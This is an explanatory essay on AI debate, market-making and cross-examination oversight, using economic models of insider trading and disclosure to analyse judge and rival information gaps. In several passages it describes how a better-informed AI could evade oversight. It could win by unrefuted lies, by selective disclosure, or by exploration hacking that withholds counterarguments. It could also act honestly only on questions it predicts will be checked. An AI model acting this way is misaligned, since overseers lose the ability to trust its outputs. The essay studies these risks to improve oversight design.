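# Debate, market and cross-examination oversight when one side knows far more than the rest

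## Three oversight schemes and the kinds of information advantage

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable system. It grew out of the way developers train AI models, in which people, or other models standing in for them, rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more common. This works only if the rater can tell good work from bad. But human judges have limited skill and time, and the systems they rate may come to match or exceed them on a wide range of tasks, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

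Debate, market making and cross-examination are proposals for overseeing AI systems by setting informed parties against each other in front of a less informed judge. Courts and financial markets work on a similar principle, and both can go wrong when one participant knows far more than the others. For instance, a dealer who quotes a price to better-informed customers faces adverse selection, meaning that the offer tends to attract customers whose private information makes it a bad deal for the dealer. An AI system under supervision may have an information advantage over its judge, its opponent or both, and the consequences differ.

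### The case for an opponent

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe someone who knows no physics hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look. They expect this contract to produce lazy and incorrect answers. AI training can have the same problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) report that a model trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) learns to fool its language-model judge into giving high reward, and that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem.

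*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the reasoning for including an opponent. A supervisor can perform some tasks, and can check the results of others without being able to perform them. For harder tasks, the supervisor cannot check the results unaided, but might recognise a flaw once somebody pointed it out. The alleged flaw may be spurious, so somebody must be able to answer the objection, and somebody else to rebut that answer. The paper illustrates this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by the champion program AlphaZero is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first can reply, and when the game ends the novice only has to count the score.

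All of this depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. The claim assumes an opponent who knows enough to refute the lie.

### Who speaks, who earns what, who decides

In debate, two models receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and may be told, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The original rules let each debater choose its answer, and both may choose the same one. Many later experiments instead assign opposite answers, so one debater has to defend a false one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one informed party argues to the judge unopposed.

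Hubinger (2020) proposed market making in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the market maker, forecasts what the judge will end up believing. The forecast plays the role of the price that a market maker in a financial market posts for others to buy or sell at. A second model, the trader, produces a statement meant to move the judge as far as possible from the forecast. The two repeat this until the forecast stops changing. The market maker earns reward for accuracy and the trader for the size of the shift, both measured by the judge's opinion after reading the statements. As a commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out, the judge has a harder task than in debate, because it has to draw the right conclusion from the arguments rather than say which of two is better.

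Cross-examination adds questioning to a debate. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier and puts a question of at most 200 characters to a copy of the opponent from that point in the debate. The copy has no access to anything that came later, so it cannot tailor its answer to the current argument. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, ten for example, and choose which answer to show. The judge still decides the debate, and there is no separate reward for cross-examination, but the questioner can use contradictory answers as evidence against the opponent.

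### Judge gap and rival gap

Suppose a seller has tested all ten parts of a machine and says that every one works, but the seventh has a crack. The judge, who has to decide whether to buy the machine, has time to open two parts. A rival, who earns a fee if the judge turns the machine down, has tested either all ten parts or none.

A judge who hears only the seller and opens two parts at random has a one in five chance of finding the crack. The odds are worse if the seller suggests which parts to open. A rival who has tested every part can identify the seventh as the cracked one, and the judge needs to open only that part to confirm it. A rival who has tested nothing can only guess, so the odds return to one in five. If the machine is sound, either rival may still claim that a part is broken, but the judge can open that part and find nothing wrong.

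The judge gap is the difference between what the judge knows and what the speakers know. The rival gap is the difference between what one speaker knows and what its opponent knows. With a fully informed rival, the machine has a wide judge gap and no rival gap, and the sale ends correctly even though the judge has looked at a tenth of the evidence. Debate was designed for that situation. With an ignorant rival, the judge is no worse informed than before but is no longer protected. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute.

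The rival gap also changes what a judge can learn from silence. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues played, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may reveal a single pixel. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he reveals nothing, the judge may take her statement as true. The inference works because Bob has seen the photograph. In the same way, when a fully informed rival with a fee at stake names no faulty part, the judge has good reason to think there is none. The judge learns nothing from an ignorant rival's silence, and a judge who mistakes that rival for an informed one may buy the cracked machine with more confidence than if there had been no rival.

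### Where an advantage comes from

Private facts are the easiest advantage to arrange in an experiment, because the researcher only has to show the speakers a document and hide it from the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this setup as a substitute for a real difference in intelligence, at a time when few AI systems surpassed people at anything. They described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

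Hiding a document from the judge does not reproduce a gap in skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that the lasting differences between people and superhuman systems will probably include mathematical and logical reasoning as well as creativity. They therefore added tasks in which the judge and the speakers see the same material and differ only in skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hide no document. Their debaters are two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, and their judges are human non-experts or models that rank lower on standard benchmarks. Carro and colleagues concede that rankings are a limited measure of the gap, but prefer them because they reflect many abilities at once, whereas access to a text, a tool or a written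 chain of reasoning is only one factor. The distinction matters for any remedy because a speaker can close part of a factual gap by quoting the document, but cannot pass on skill that way.

A party with the same facts and ability as another can still have an advantage if it has had more time to compute. Barnes and colleagues give an example about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but a dishonest debater claims nine. When asked for a breakdown, the debater has to put the extra prime somewhere, so it claims there are five up to 10, when there are four. When asked again, it claims there are two between 5 and 10, and the judge can check directly that 7 is the only one. Each step halves the range, so about thirty steps would reduce a dispute over the primes below a billion to a dispute over one number.

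The judge does almost no work in this procedure, but the honest debater has to know at every step which half contains the error, and that may take as much calculation as the original count. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory let the honest side run an exponential number of steps, which multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. They designed protocols in which, under the conditions of their proofs, the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

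The hardest advantage to deal with may be knowledge that its holder cannot put into words. Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described graduate-level science questions that rely on a field's tradecraft, which "isn't generally written down", according to the slides. Bowman guessed that one chemistry question depended on knowing that an intermediate product is yellow, which many papers about the compounds might never mention. Barnes and colleagues found a clearer case in a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed beyond doubt what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues stopped using questions of this type, and said that they neither expect nor require debate to work when a debater can offer only observations. This restriction is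 sensible for an experiment, but it excludes a kind of expertise that a capable model might well have, because it may have absorbed regularities from its training data that it cannot explain.

### Hard evidence and soft claims

Hard evidence is information that its holder can withhold but cannot fake, because the judge can check it once shown. A soft claim is a statement that the judge cannot check. The seller's claim that the seventh part works is soft until the judge opens the part. If the manufacturer had sealed all ten parts, even the fully informed rival would be of little use, since the judge would have one person's word against another's. Similarly, Irving and colleagues point out that two parties cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the result.

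Debate designers therefore try to give judges something they can check. Kenton and colleagues gave judges a tool that checks whether a quoted passage appears in the hidden article. Bowman wanted debaters to back factual claims with links to scientific papers or with code that the judge can run.

Checkable evidence can still mislead, because the speaker chooses what to show. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which had to decide between the digits they claimed. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but a dishonest one could choose pixels that suited its story. Debate still raised the judge's accuracy with six pixels to 88.9%, from 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 was especially easy to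 pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules allowed players to reveal only the bright pixels of the pen stroke. The honest player therefore couldn't prove that a figure wasn't an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a line. Both players knew exactly the same things, so a difference in knowledge between them cannot explain the failure.

### What it means for a scheme to break down

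The judge may fail by ignoring everyone. Bowman's version of debate deliberately lets a judge stay at 50-50 if neither side has made a complete case, and Bowman accepts many unresolved debates as long as the resolved ones are decided correctly. Irving and colleagues similarly say that when questions are too hard, honest ignorance is fine but successful lies could be disastrous. However, a judge who never believes anyone rejects good machines along with cracked ones, and such verdicts give a developer no training signal.

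In the second kind of breakdown, the judge believes the wrong party and buys the cracked machine. This mistake does more harm during training, because the reward also strengthens whatever behaviour produced the deception.

The informed party may also withhold what it knows, even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Suppose the seventh and ninth parts both have cracks. The rival mentions the seventh, the sale falls through, and the judge never hears about the ninth. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how debaters who say only true things and lead the judge to the right answer can still influence what else the judge learns by choosing which truths to present, how to frame them and in what order. Buhl and colleagues worry about a version that arises in training, which they call exploration hacking. A model avoids certain good counterarguments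 to keep humans from learning about them, and because it never tries them, training never reinforces them. An experiment that records only how often the judge is right can miss withholding altogether.

### Why copies of one model usually know the same things

Most debate proposals keep the rival gap small by having a model argue against itself. In this setup, called self-play, both debaters run on the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Irving and colleagues recommend self-play as an easy way to match the two sides in strength. Barnes and colleagues also rely on the debaters being copies when they analyse cross-examination, because the honest debater then knows how the dishonest one would answer a question, or at least how often it would give each answer.

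Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, reaches a similar result using a geometric model of what two systems know. If the systems have identical training data, neither has private information, and debate achieves nothing that a single system couldn't achieve by evaluating its own answers. This is only a limited argument against self-play, because the judge in the geometric model scores every answer correctly. The calculation therefore measures what two debaters gain by pooling their knowledge and omits the benefit of having someone present who can expose a lie.

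Two copies of a model with the same weights can still have different information during a debate, because each has limited time to think and one may find an argument that the other misses. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the internal numerical states behind its earlier statements. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute to the judge's satisfaction.

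The gap is wider when the copies have had different experiences. Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI company that runs two copies of one system. One copy, the researcher, works inside a sealed data centre for perhaps twelve hours, runs whatever code it likes and returns something like a research paper. The other advises the developers and cannot run code. If the company asked the adviser to criticise the paper, the adviser would have the researcher's ability but would not have seen its work, and might be unable to tell which experiments the researcher had run and left out. Different training data can produce the same imbalance between separate models. Young's classification includes cases where one debater knows of a better answer that the other does not, and cases where each knows part of an answer that neither could put together alone.

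## A market maker who trades against an insider

Economists have worked out in some detail when private information stops a trade and when it only makes the trade more expensive. The simplest case has an informed seller, an uninformed buyer and no rival. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) considers second-hand cars. Owners learn from driving a car whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

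Suppose that car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. (Akerlof's scale runs from 0 to 2; the textbook chapter *Market for Lemons* has the version used here.) Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But at a price of 0.6, only owners who value their cars at less than 0.6 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.3, so a buyer would pay 0.6 for a car worth 0.45 to them on average. If the price drops to 0.4, the better cars leave the market, the average quality falls to 0.2, and a buyer would pay 0.4 for a car worth 0.3. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

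The market wouldn't collapse if buyers valued cars at more than twice their worth to the owners. Every car would then sell. A little reliable information also helps. If buyers know that an inspector has scrapped every car below 0.1, some cars can sell at a price of 0.3, because the cars on offer at that price average 0.2 and are worth 0.3 to a buyer. If the inspector scraps everything below one third, all the remaining cars can sell, even though buyers still can't tell them apart.

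Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, and the average customer becomes more expensive to insure. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The figures fit his explanation but don't prove it. Group insurance was the most common kind and generally came with a job, so many older people may have lacked coverage because they had retired.

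### How the market maker sets its prices

A market maker has to post prices first and let customers choose, whereas a car buyer can inspect the offer and walk away. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models this problem. The market maker announces an ask, the price at which it will sell one unit of an asset, and a bid, the price at which it will buy one. A trader arrives and buys, sells or leaves, and the market maker then revises its prices. Some traders are insiders with private information about the asset. The others are noise traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as a sudden need for cash. Competition between market makers drives the expected profit on each trade to zero.

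*Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) uses a simplified version in which the asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 1. Suppose both values are equally likely, and a share m of traders are insiders who know which it is. Insiders buy if the asset is worth 1 and sell if it is worth 0, while noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell.

If the asset is worth 1, the next order is a purchase with probability m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2. If it is worth 0, only noise traders buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. By Bayes' rule, a purchase raises the probability that the asset is worth 1 from one half to (1 + m)/2. That probability is also the asset's expected value given a purchase, so it is the ask at which the market maker breaks even. The same reasoning gives a bid of (1 − m)/2. The spread, or difference between the two prices, is m.

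With 20% insiders, the ask is 0.60 and the bid is 0.40. Suppose 100 traders face that ask. If the asset is worth 1, the 20 insiders and 40 of the noise traders buy, and the market maker loses 0.40 on each of the 60 sales. If it is worth 0, only 40 noise traders buy, and the market maker gains 0.60 on each sale. The loss and the gain are both 24, so the market maker breaks even on average. It never finds out who the insiders are. It charges everyone the same spread, so the noise traders pay for the insiders' profits.

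The market maker also learns from the orders. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 1 by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and each sale divides them by the same amount. Touzo and colleagues show that prices converge on the true value, and that they do so faster when there are more insiders. By Glosten and Milgrom's formula, moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 229 trades on average with 10% insiders and about 57 with 20%. Doubling the insiders' share therefore doubles the opening spread, but their advantage lasts only about a quarter as long.

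### When the noise traders leave

So far the noise traders have traded at any price. Suppose each of them gains 0.2 from making a trade, perhaps because the cash is more useful now than later. Buying at the ask or selling at the bid costs them half the spread, or m/2, relative to the asset's expected value. With 30% insiders, the cost is 0.15 and the trade is still worthwhile. Once m passes 0.4, the cost exceeds 0.2 and the noise traders leave. Only insiders remain, so the market maker stops trading because it would lose money at any ask below 1 and any bid above 0.

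With 39% insiders, the market maker needs only about 14 trades to become 99% sure of the asset's value, but with 41% it makes no trades and learns nothing. Glosten and Milgrom point out that the market then stays closed until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way, because the trades that would have revealed it no longer happen.

The threshold depends on how much the noise traders want to trade. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, where noise traders differ in how eager they are, 30% insiders can be enough to stop all buying while selling continues, for instance if the high value starts out with a probability of 20%. But if the noise traders will trade at any price, the market never closes, because the market maker can always raise its ask until its gains from them cover its losses to the insiders.

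### An insider who holds back

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) reached a different result with a single insider who chooses how much to trade. The insider, who knows the asset's value, places an order at the same time as noise traders place random ones. The market makers see only the total and set one price, equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

A large order moves the price against the insider. Suppose each unit ordered moves the price by L, and the insider knows that the asset is worth d more than the market makers initially expect. An order of x units brings an expected profit of (d − Lx)x, which is greatest when x = d/(2L). An order of that size moves the price halfway to the true value. The market makers anticipate this strategy and set L = S/(2N), where S is the standard deviation of the asset's value and N is that of the noise traders' total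 order. After the trade, the variance of the market makers' beliefs about the value is half what it was.

*The Privacy Subsidy* (Nakamura, 2026), which applies the model to cryptocurrency exchanges, calls this the half-revealing property. It holds for all values of S and N. With more noise trading, the insider places larger orders and earns more, but reveals the same proportion of the secret.

For example, suppose S is $10 and N is 1,000 shares. Each share ordered then moves the price by half a cent, so an order for 1,000 shares moves it by $5. If the insider's advantage doubles, so that S is $20, each share moves the price by one cent. The price still reveals half the variance, but because the variance is larger, the typical error left in the price grows from about $7 to about $14, which leaves somebody relying on that price worse off than before.

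If a second insider with the same knowledge competes with the first, each has less reason to hold back, because the other's order will move the price anyway. The same algebra shows that the price reveals two-thirds of the variance with two competing insiders and nine-tenths with nine. In debate terms, the judge gap is as wide as before, but removing the rival gap brings out more of what the insiders know. If the insiders traded as one, the share would fall back to half.

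Glosten and Milgrom's market can shut down while Kyle's stays open, and the way each handles orders does not seem to explain why. Glosten and Milgrom's market maker fills orders one at a time, at separate prices for buying and selling, while Kyle's combines them and sets a single price. But Li and Xing (2013), in *Asymptotic Glosten Milgrom Equilibrium*, studied a version of the Glosten-Milgrom model with an insider who plans its trades to maximise profit, and found that the insider's strategy approaches the one in Kyle's model as the orders become smaller.

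The treatment of noise traders matters more. Kyle's noise traders keep trading however much they lose. In the example with S at $10, they lose an average of $5,000 a round, or more than $6 for each share they trade, and both figures double when S doubles. Given the choice, anyone whose reason for trading was worth less than that would stay away. The models also measure the insider's advantage differently. In the first, m is the chance of meeting someone who knows the value, while in Kyle's, S measures how much there is to know.

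### Trading for reasons other than information

Even a very small information advantage can prevent trade if nobody has another reason to trade. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved what is now called the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Suppose risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that benefits both sides, and then some receive private information. If everyone reasons correctly about everyone else, they will not trade again.

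For example, somebody offers to sell you a ticket for 50 cents that pays either $1 or nothing. You know the seller doesn't need the cash and has seen a hint that is right 51% of the time. The seller would make this offer only after a bad hint, so the ticket is worth 49 cents and you should refuse. If the seller lowers the price to 49 cents, the hint no longer earns a profit. The seller's advantage is tiny, but it is the only reason for the offer, so the offer reveals that the hint was bad.

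The theorem leaves open how information gets into prices if the people who have it never trade. Milgrom and Stokey raised this question and argued that price changes can reveal the information even without trade. The blog post *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their answer assumes traders can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so does not explain how the market arrives at it. Anyone who wants to use a market to extract information needs that explanation.

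Most real insiders have more than one motive. In *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns*, Bhattacharya and Spiegel (1991) studied an insider who trades partly on private information and partly to hedge, or reduce the risk of what they already own. When the information motive outweighs the hedging motive, outsiders refuse to trade and the market breaks down. An insider with a great deal of private information may therefore still find buyers if they have an obvious need to sell, while one with much less information but no such need may find none.

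### Keeping the market open

One remedy is to let the market maker lose money on some trades and recover it later on others. Glosten and Milgrom suggested that giving the market maker some monopoly power and limiting its spread would allow this, and might leave everyone better off. Glosten developed the case for a monopolist in *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* (1989). A specialist is the market maker for a particular stock on an exchange.

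In the earlier example with 50% insiders, the break-even ask is 0.75. That is 0.25 above the expected value, so noise traders who gain only 0.2 from trading stay away. A monopolist could instead quote an ask of 0.70 and a bid of 0.30, losing 0.05 on average on the first trade. If that trade is a purchase, the asset's expected value rises to 0.75. The monopolist can then quote 0.95 and 0.55, for an average profit of about 0.01 on the second trade. Profits grow as the price approaches the true value, because insiders have less to gain while noise traders still pay for the convenience of trading. A competitive market maker couldn't do this, since rivals would undercut it on the profitable trades and leave it with the early loss.

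The economist Robin Hanson proposed the logarithmic market scoring rule, which needs no noise traders. A sponsor pays for the information directly, and a formula replaces the market maker. A trader who moves the probability of an outcome from p to q receives b ln(q/p) if that outcome occurs, where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number the sponsor chooses. The trader loses money if they lowered the probability of the outcome that occurs. A trader who acts only once does best on average by moving the probability to what they believe it is.

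Each trader starts from the price that the last one left, so the payments add up to b times the logarithm of the ratio of the final price to the opening price. If there are n outcomes and all start at a probability of 1/n, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n. With b = 100 and two outcomes, the maximum loss is 69.3. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 58.8 if right and loses 160.9 if wrong. An insider who knows the answer can gain up to 69.3. The sponsor can raise b to attract more effort, but the maximum loss rises in proportion.

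Traders who can wait, or trade more than once, may have reason to conceal what they know. Suppose two coins are flipped, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and the question is whether both landed heads. The price opens at 0.25 and b is 100. Ann sees heads. If she trades first and honestly, she moves the price to 0.5 and gains 14.4 on average. If she waits for Ben to trade honestly, she can combine his information with hers and gain 34.7 on average. Ben has the same incentive to wait, and while both wait the price stays at 0.25.

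Ann can also bluff. Suppose she has seen tails, so she knows the answer is no. She would earn 28.8 by honestly moving the price to zero. If she instead raises it to 0.5, as though she had seen heads, she loses 40.5 on that trade. But if Ben believes her and has seen heads himself, he may push the price up to 0.99, and Ann then gains 460.5 by moving it to zero. Ben has an even chance of having seen heads, so the bluff earns her about 190 on average. A more suspicious Ben would move the price less, but then his honest information would also reach the market more slowly. The limit on the sponsor's loss still holds, since most of Ann's profit comes from Ben, but it doesn't keep the price accurate in the meantime.

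### Insiders who bet and traders nobody understands

Public prediction markets, where people bet on events, have made this kind of advantage easy to use. In January 2026, news organisations reported that an account opened on one such market, Polymarket, the month before had bet roughly $32,000 that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of January. It made more than $400,000 when US forces captured him on 3 January. The timing of the bet strongly suggested that the account's owner had inside knowledge.

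Those figures imply that the account paid less than eight cents on average for contracts that each returned a dollar. The price therefore still made the event look unlikely to other people while the account was buying. Polymarket matches bettors with one another and has no sponsor to absorb losses, so the money came from people on the other side of the bet. As in Kyle's model, an insider among many other bettors could make a large profit before the price reflected much of what the insider knew.

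Those bettors at least understood what the insider might know. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a working outline for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, considers traders whose reasoning other people cannot follow. It distinguishes asymmetric information from what it calls asymmetric understanding. Under asymmetric information, one side knows more facts, but both could describe the situation in the same terms. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other side's best account of its opponent is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier's example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which expert commentators at first took for a mistake.

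Traders can read information from a price only if they know roughly how other people's information gets into it. Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could deprive people of this understanding, so that people would withdraw sooner and markets would fail at a smaller advantage than before. The proposed remedy is to keep a slow, simple market for people separate from a fast one for AI systems, so that the human market can carry on if the AI market fails. Brunnermeier is sceptical of making a human approve large trades, because a person who can't understand a trade approves it blindly.

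Brunnermeier describes the argument as speculative, and it has no formal model of when breakdown would occur. A worse outcome seems possible under the Glosten-Milgrom model, where the market maker can protect itself because it knows how often insiders arrive. If it thinks 10% of traders are insiders when the true share is 30%, it quotes 0.55 and 0.45, the noise traders stay, and it loses an average of 0.10 per trade. People leave early only if they realise how little they understand. Otherwise, the market stays open and the insider keeps making money.

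### From markets to oversight

An AI system under oversight has an advantage much like an insider's, but three of the conditions that shape these results are different.

The first is the presence of noise traders. In a debate, every statement comes from a party that the judge knows to be informed and to want a particular verdict, as in a market where m is 1. Glosten and Milgrom's ask would then be 1 and the bid 0, and no useful trade could happen. An overseer therefore has to reward the parties for information itself, as Hanson's sponsor pays traders for it. The reward is given in training and costs the developer no money, so its size is not much of an obstacle. Mistaken rewards are a bigger concern than mistaken payments in a market, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned them.

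The second difference is that a market maker facing too many insiders can widen its spread until trading stops, but a judge who must pick a winner in every debate can't opt out. Such a judge is like a market maker that must quote 0.60 and 0.40 when half of its customers are insiders, and so loses 0.15 on the average trade. Bowman's rule that a judge may stay at 50-50 restores some of the market maker's protection but weakens the training signal.

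Compulsory participation also helps because Akerlof's market fails when the owners of good cars withdraw, but an honest debater cannot withdraw. The debater can still leave things out, and what a judge should conclude from an omission is a separate problem. Training can also produce something close to a lemons market, in which answers that only look good drive out good ones that take more work, as with the physicist paid on appearances.

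The third difference is the most serious. All of these markets rely on the asset eventually paying what it is really worth. Insiders profit by trading towards that value, which is why their trades inform others. In many cases where developers want oversight, nobody ever learns the right answer, so the judge's verdict has to take its place. Hubinger's market-making proposal, for instance, rewards both models according to what the judge ends up believing. Under Hanson's rule with b = 100, a trader who moved the price of a false claim from 0.5 to 0.9 and then persuaded the judge to accept it would collect 58.8, the same as if the claim were true. The price would still converge, but on the judge's verdict. An equally informed rival could correct it only by changing the judge's mind, as in a debate.

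Occasional checks against the truth help, but how much they help depends on how the unchecked questions are settled. Suppose a developer investigates 10% of questions thoroughly and settles the rest by the judge's verdict. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who knows that a claim is false, but is sure of persuading the judge that it is true, does best by setting its price at 0.9. To bring the price below 0.5, the developer would have to investigate more than half of all questions.

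If the developer instead cancels all payments on the questions it does not investigate, honest trading is the trader's best strategy however few questions the developer checks, provided that the trader acts only once and can't predict which questions will be chosen. If the developer checks 5% of questions, it would have to make b twenty times as large to keep the average incentive the same. The scheme works only if the developer can establish the truth about some questions at an acceptable cost, and if the trader can't tell those questions from the ones nobody can check. A capable model may well be able to tell, and it would then have no reason to be honest about the uncheckable ones.

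## Disclosure by an interested party and the burden of proof

Economists use models of persuasion to study what a judge should conclude from an omission. In these models, an interested party holds hard evidence and chooses how much of it to show. Under some conditions, an ignorant judge can learn everything from one biased party, even with no rival present and however much more that party knows than the judge.

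### How silence gives a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that may each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, but buyers can count them only after paying. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because a buyer could prove the lie afterwards.

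Suppose each box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and the seller labels none of them. Buyers expect 50 apples and pay for that many, so the seller could earn more on any box with over 50 by labelling it. The unlabelled boxes then hold 25 on average, so the seller gains by labelling those with more than 25 as well. That lowers the average to about 12, and so on until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. Vague labels don't help the seller. Buyers will read "at least six apples" as exactly six, because with seven in the box the seller would have written "at least seven".

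In Grossman's model, as in Akerlof's car market, the best goods leave the pool first, but they leave because the seller can prove their quality, and they still sell at their full value. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with the seller. They only have to work out which sellers would profit from keeping quiet.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and may conceal any of them. The salesman can always tell the whole truth, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the whole truth would. A buyer who interprets reports correctly is right on average, so if his estimate is never too low, it can never be too high either. The salesman's reports must therefore reveal everything that matters to the buyer.

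The proof assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that this is an extreme assumption, since it means the buyer can check even the salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows.

Unravelling also requires the judge to know what the party wants and the party to know what would please the judge. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that unravelling can fail when the party is unsure of its audience's preferences, because it can't tell which facts count as good news. Debate avoids this problem by assigning sides. If a single model advises a judge who doesn't know which verdict it favours, the judge can't tell which verdict its silence counts against.

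### Two facts out of ten

Even a judge who knows that the party is holding something back may not have time to hear it all. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. He finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a machine has ten parts, each equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1, and the machine's value is the average quality of the ten. The seller can show two parts and picks the best two, which score 0.95 and 0.90. A naive judge takes them as typical and values the machine at 0.925. A sceptical judge reasons that the other eight lie between 0 and 0.90, expects them to average 0.45, and values the machine at 0.545.

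The sceptical judge learns more from the parts the seller selects than from a random selection. Two random parts leave 80% of the variance in the machine's value unresolved, while the best two leave about 55% on average, because the judge also learns that the other parts are no better than these two.

This works only if the judge knows how many facts the seller chose from. Suppose the seller tests 100 parts whose scores average 0.50 and presents the best two as the best of ten. Those two will typically score about 0.99 and 0.98, and the judge will value the machine at 0.59. The researcher model in Buhl and colleagues' sealed data centre could do the same by running 100 experiments and reporting the best two. A log of every experiment would fix this problem even if nobody had time to read the results, because the judge mainly needs the count.

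### What a rival adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) ask when competition between parties with verifiable information brings out everything relevant. Competition may be unnecessary if the judge is sophisticated and knows enough about the issues and the parties' preferences. It is not generally enough if the judge lacks that sophistication or knowledge, but the judge needs less of both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

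In the apple example, a naive judge values any unlabelled box at 50. The seller labels the boxes with more than 50 apples, and an informed rival who wants the judge's estimate to be low exposes those with fewer. Together they reveal every box, even though the judge infers nothing from a missing label.

This protection requires the side that gains from disclosure to have the evidence. Only the rival gains from revealing that a box holds ten apples. If the rival doesn't know what is in the box, the naive judge pays for 50 apples, although poorly filled boxes like this one hold about 25 on average. If the seller were the ignorant one, the judge would undervalue fuller boxes, since nobody would speak up for them. When the seller knows more than the rival, the judge's only defence against overvaluing bad boxes is therefore scepticism, and people often have too little of it. In laboratory tests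 of unravelling, they tend to be too generous in guessing what a silent party is hiding.

### When the party may have nothing to show

Scepticism is harder to apply when the party may have no evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has no forecast, and managers without a forecast can't prove that they have none.

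Suppose the value in question is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the party has evidence of it with probability q. Call the judge's estimate after silence t. The party shows any value above t and hides any value below it. Silence can then arise in two ways. With probability 1 − q the party has no evidence, and the value averages 1/2. With probability qt it has evidence and is hiding it, and the value averages t/2. The judge's estimate is the weighted average of the two, as in the general formula given by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*:

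t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / (1 − q + qt)

The solution is t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q, where q is the probability that the party has evidence. If q is 0.5, the judge values silence at 0.41, and the party hides the worst 41% of what it finds. The value of t falls to 0.24 when q is 0.9, to 0.09 when q is 0.99, and to 0 when q is 1, where unravelling is complete.

In this model the judge learns more as the party becomes better informed, whereas a market maker facing more and more insiders may have to stop trading. The judge can discount for an advantage it knows about, but the discount hurts honest parties. When q is 0.99, a party that really has nothing to disclose gets a valuation of 0.09, although the value in such cases averages 0.5.

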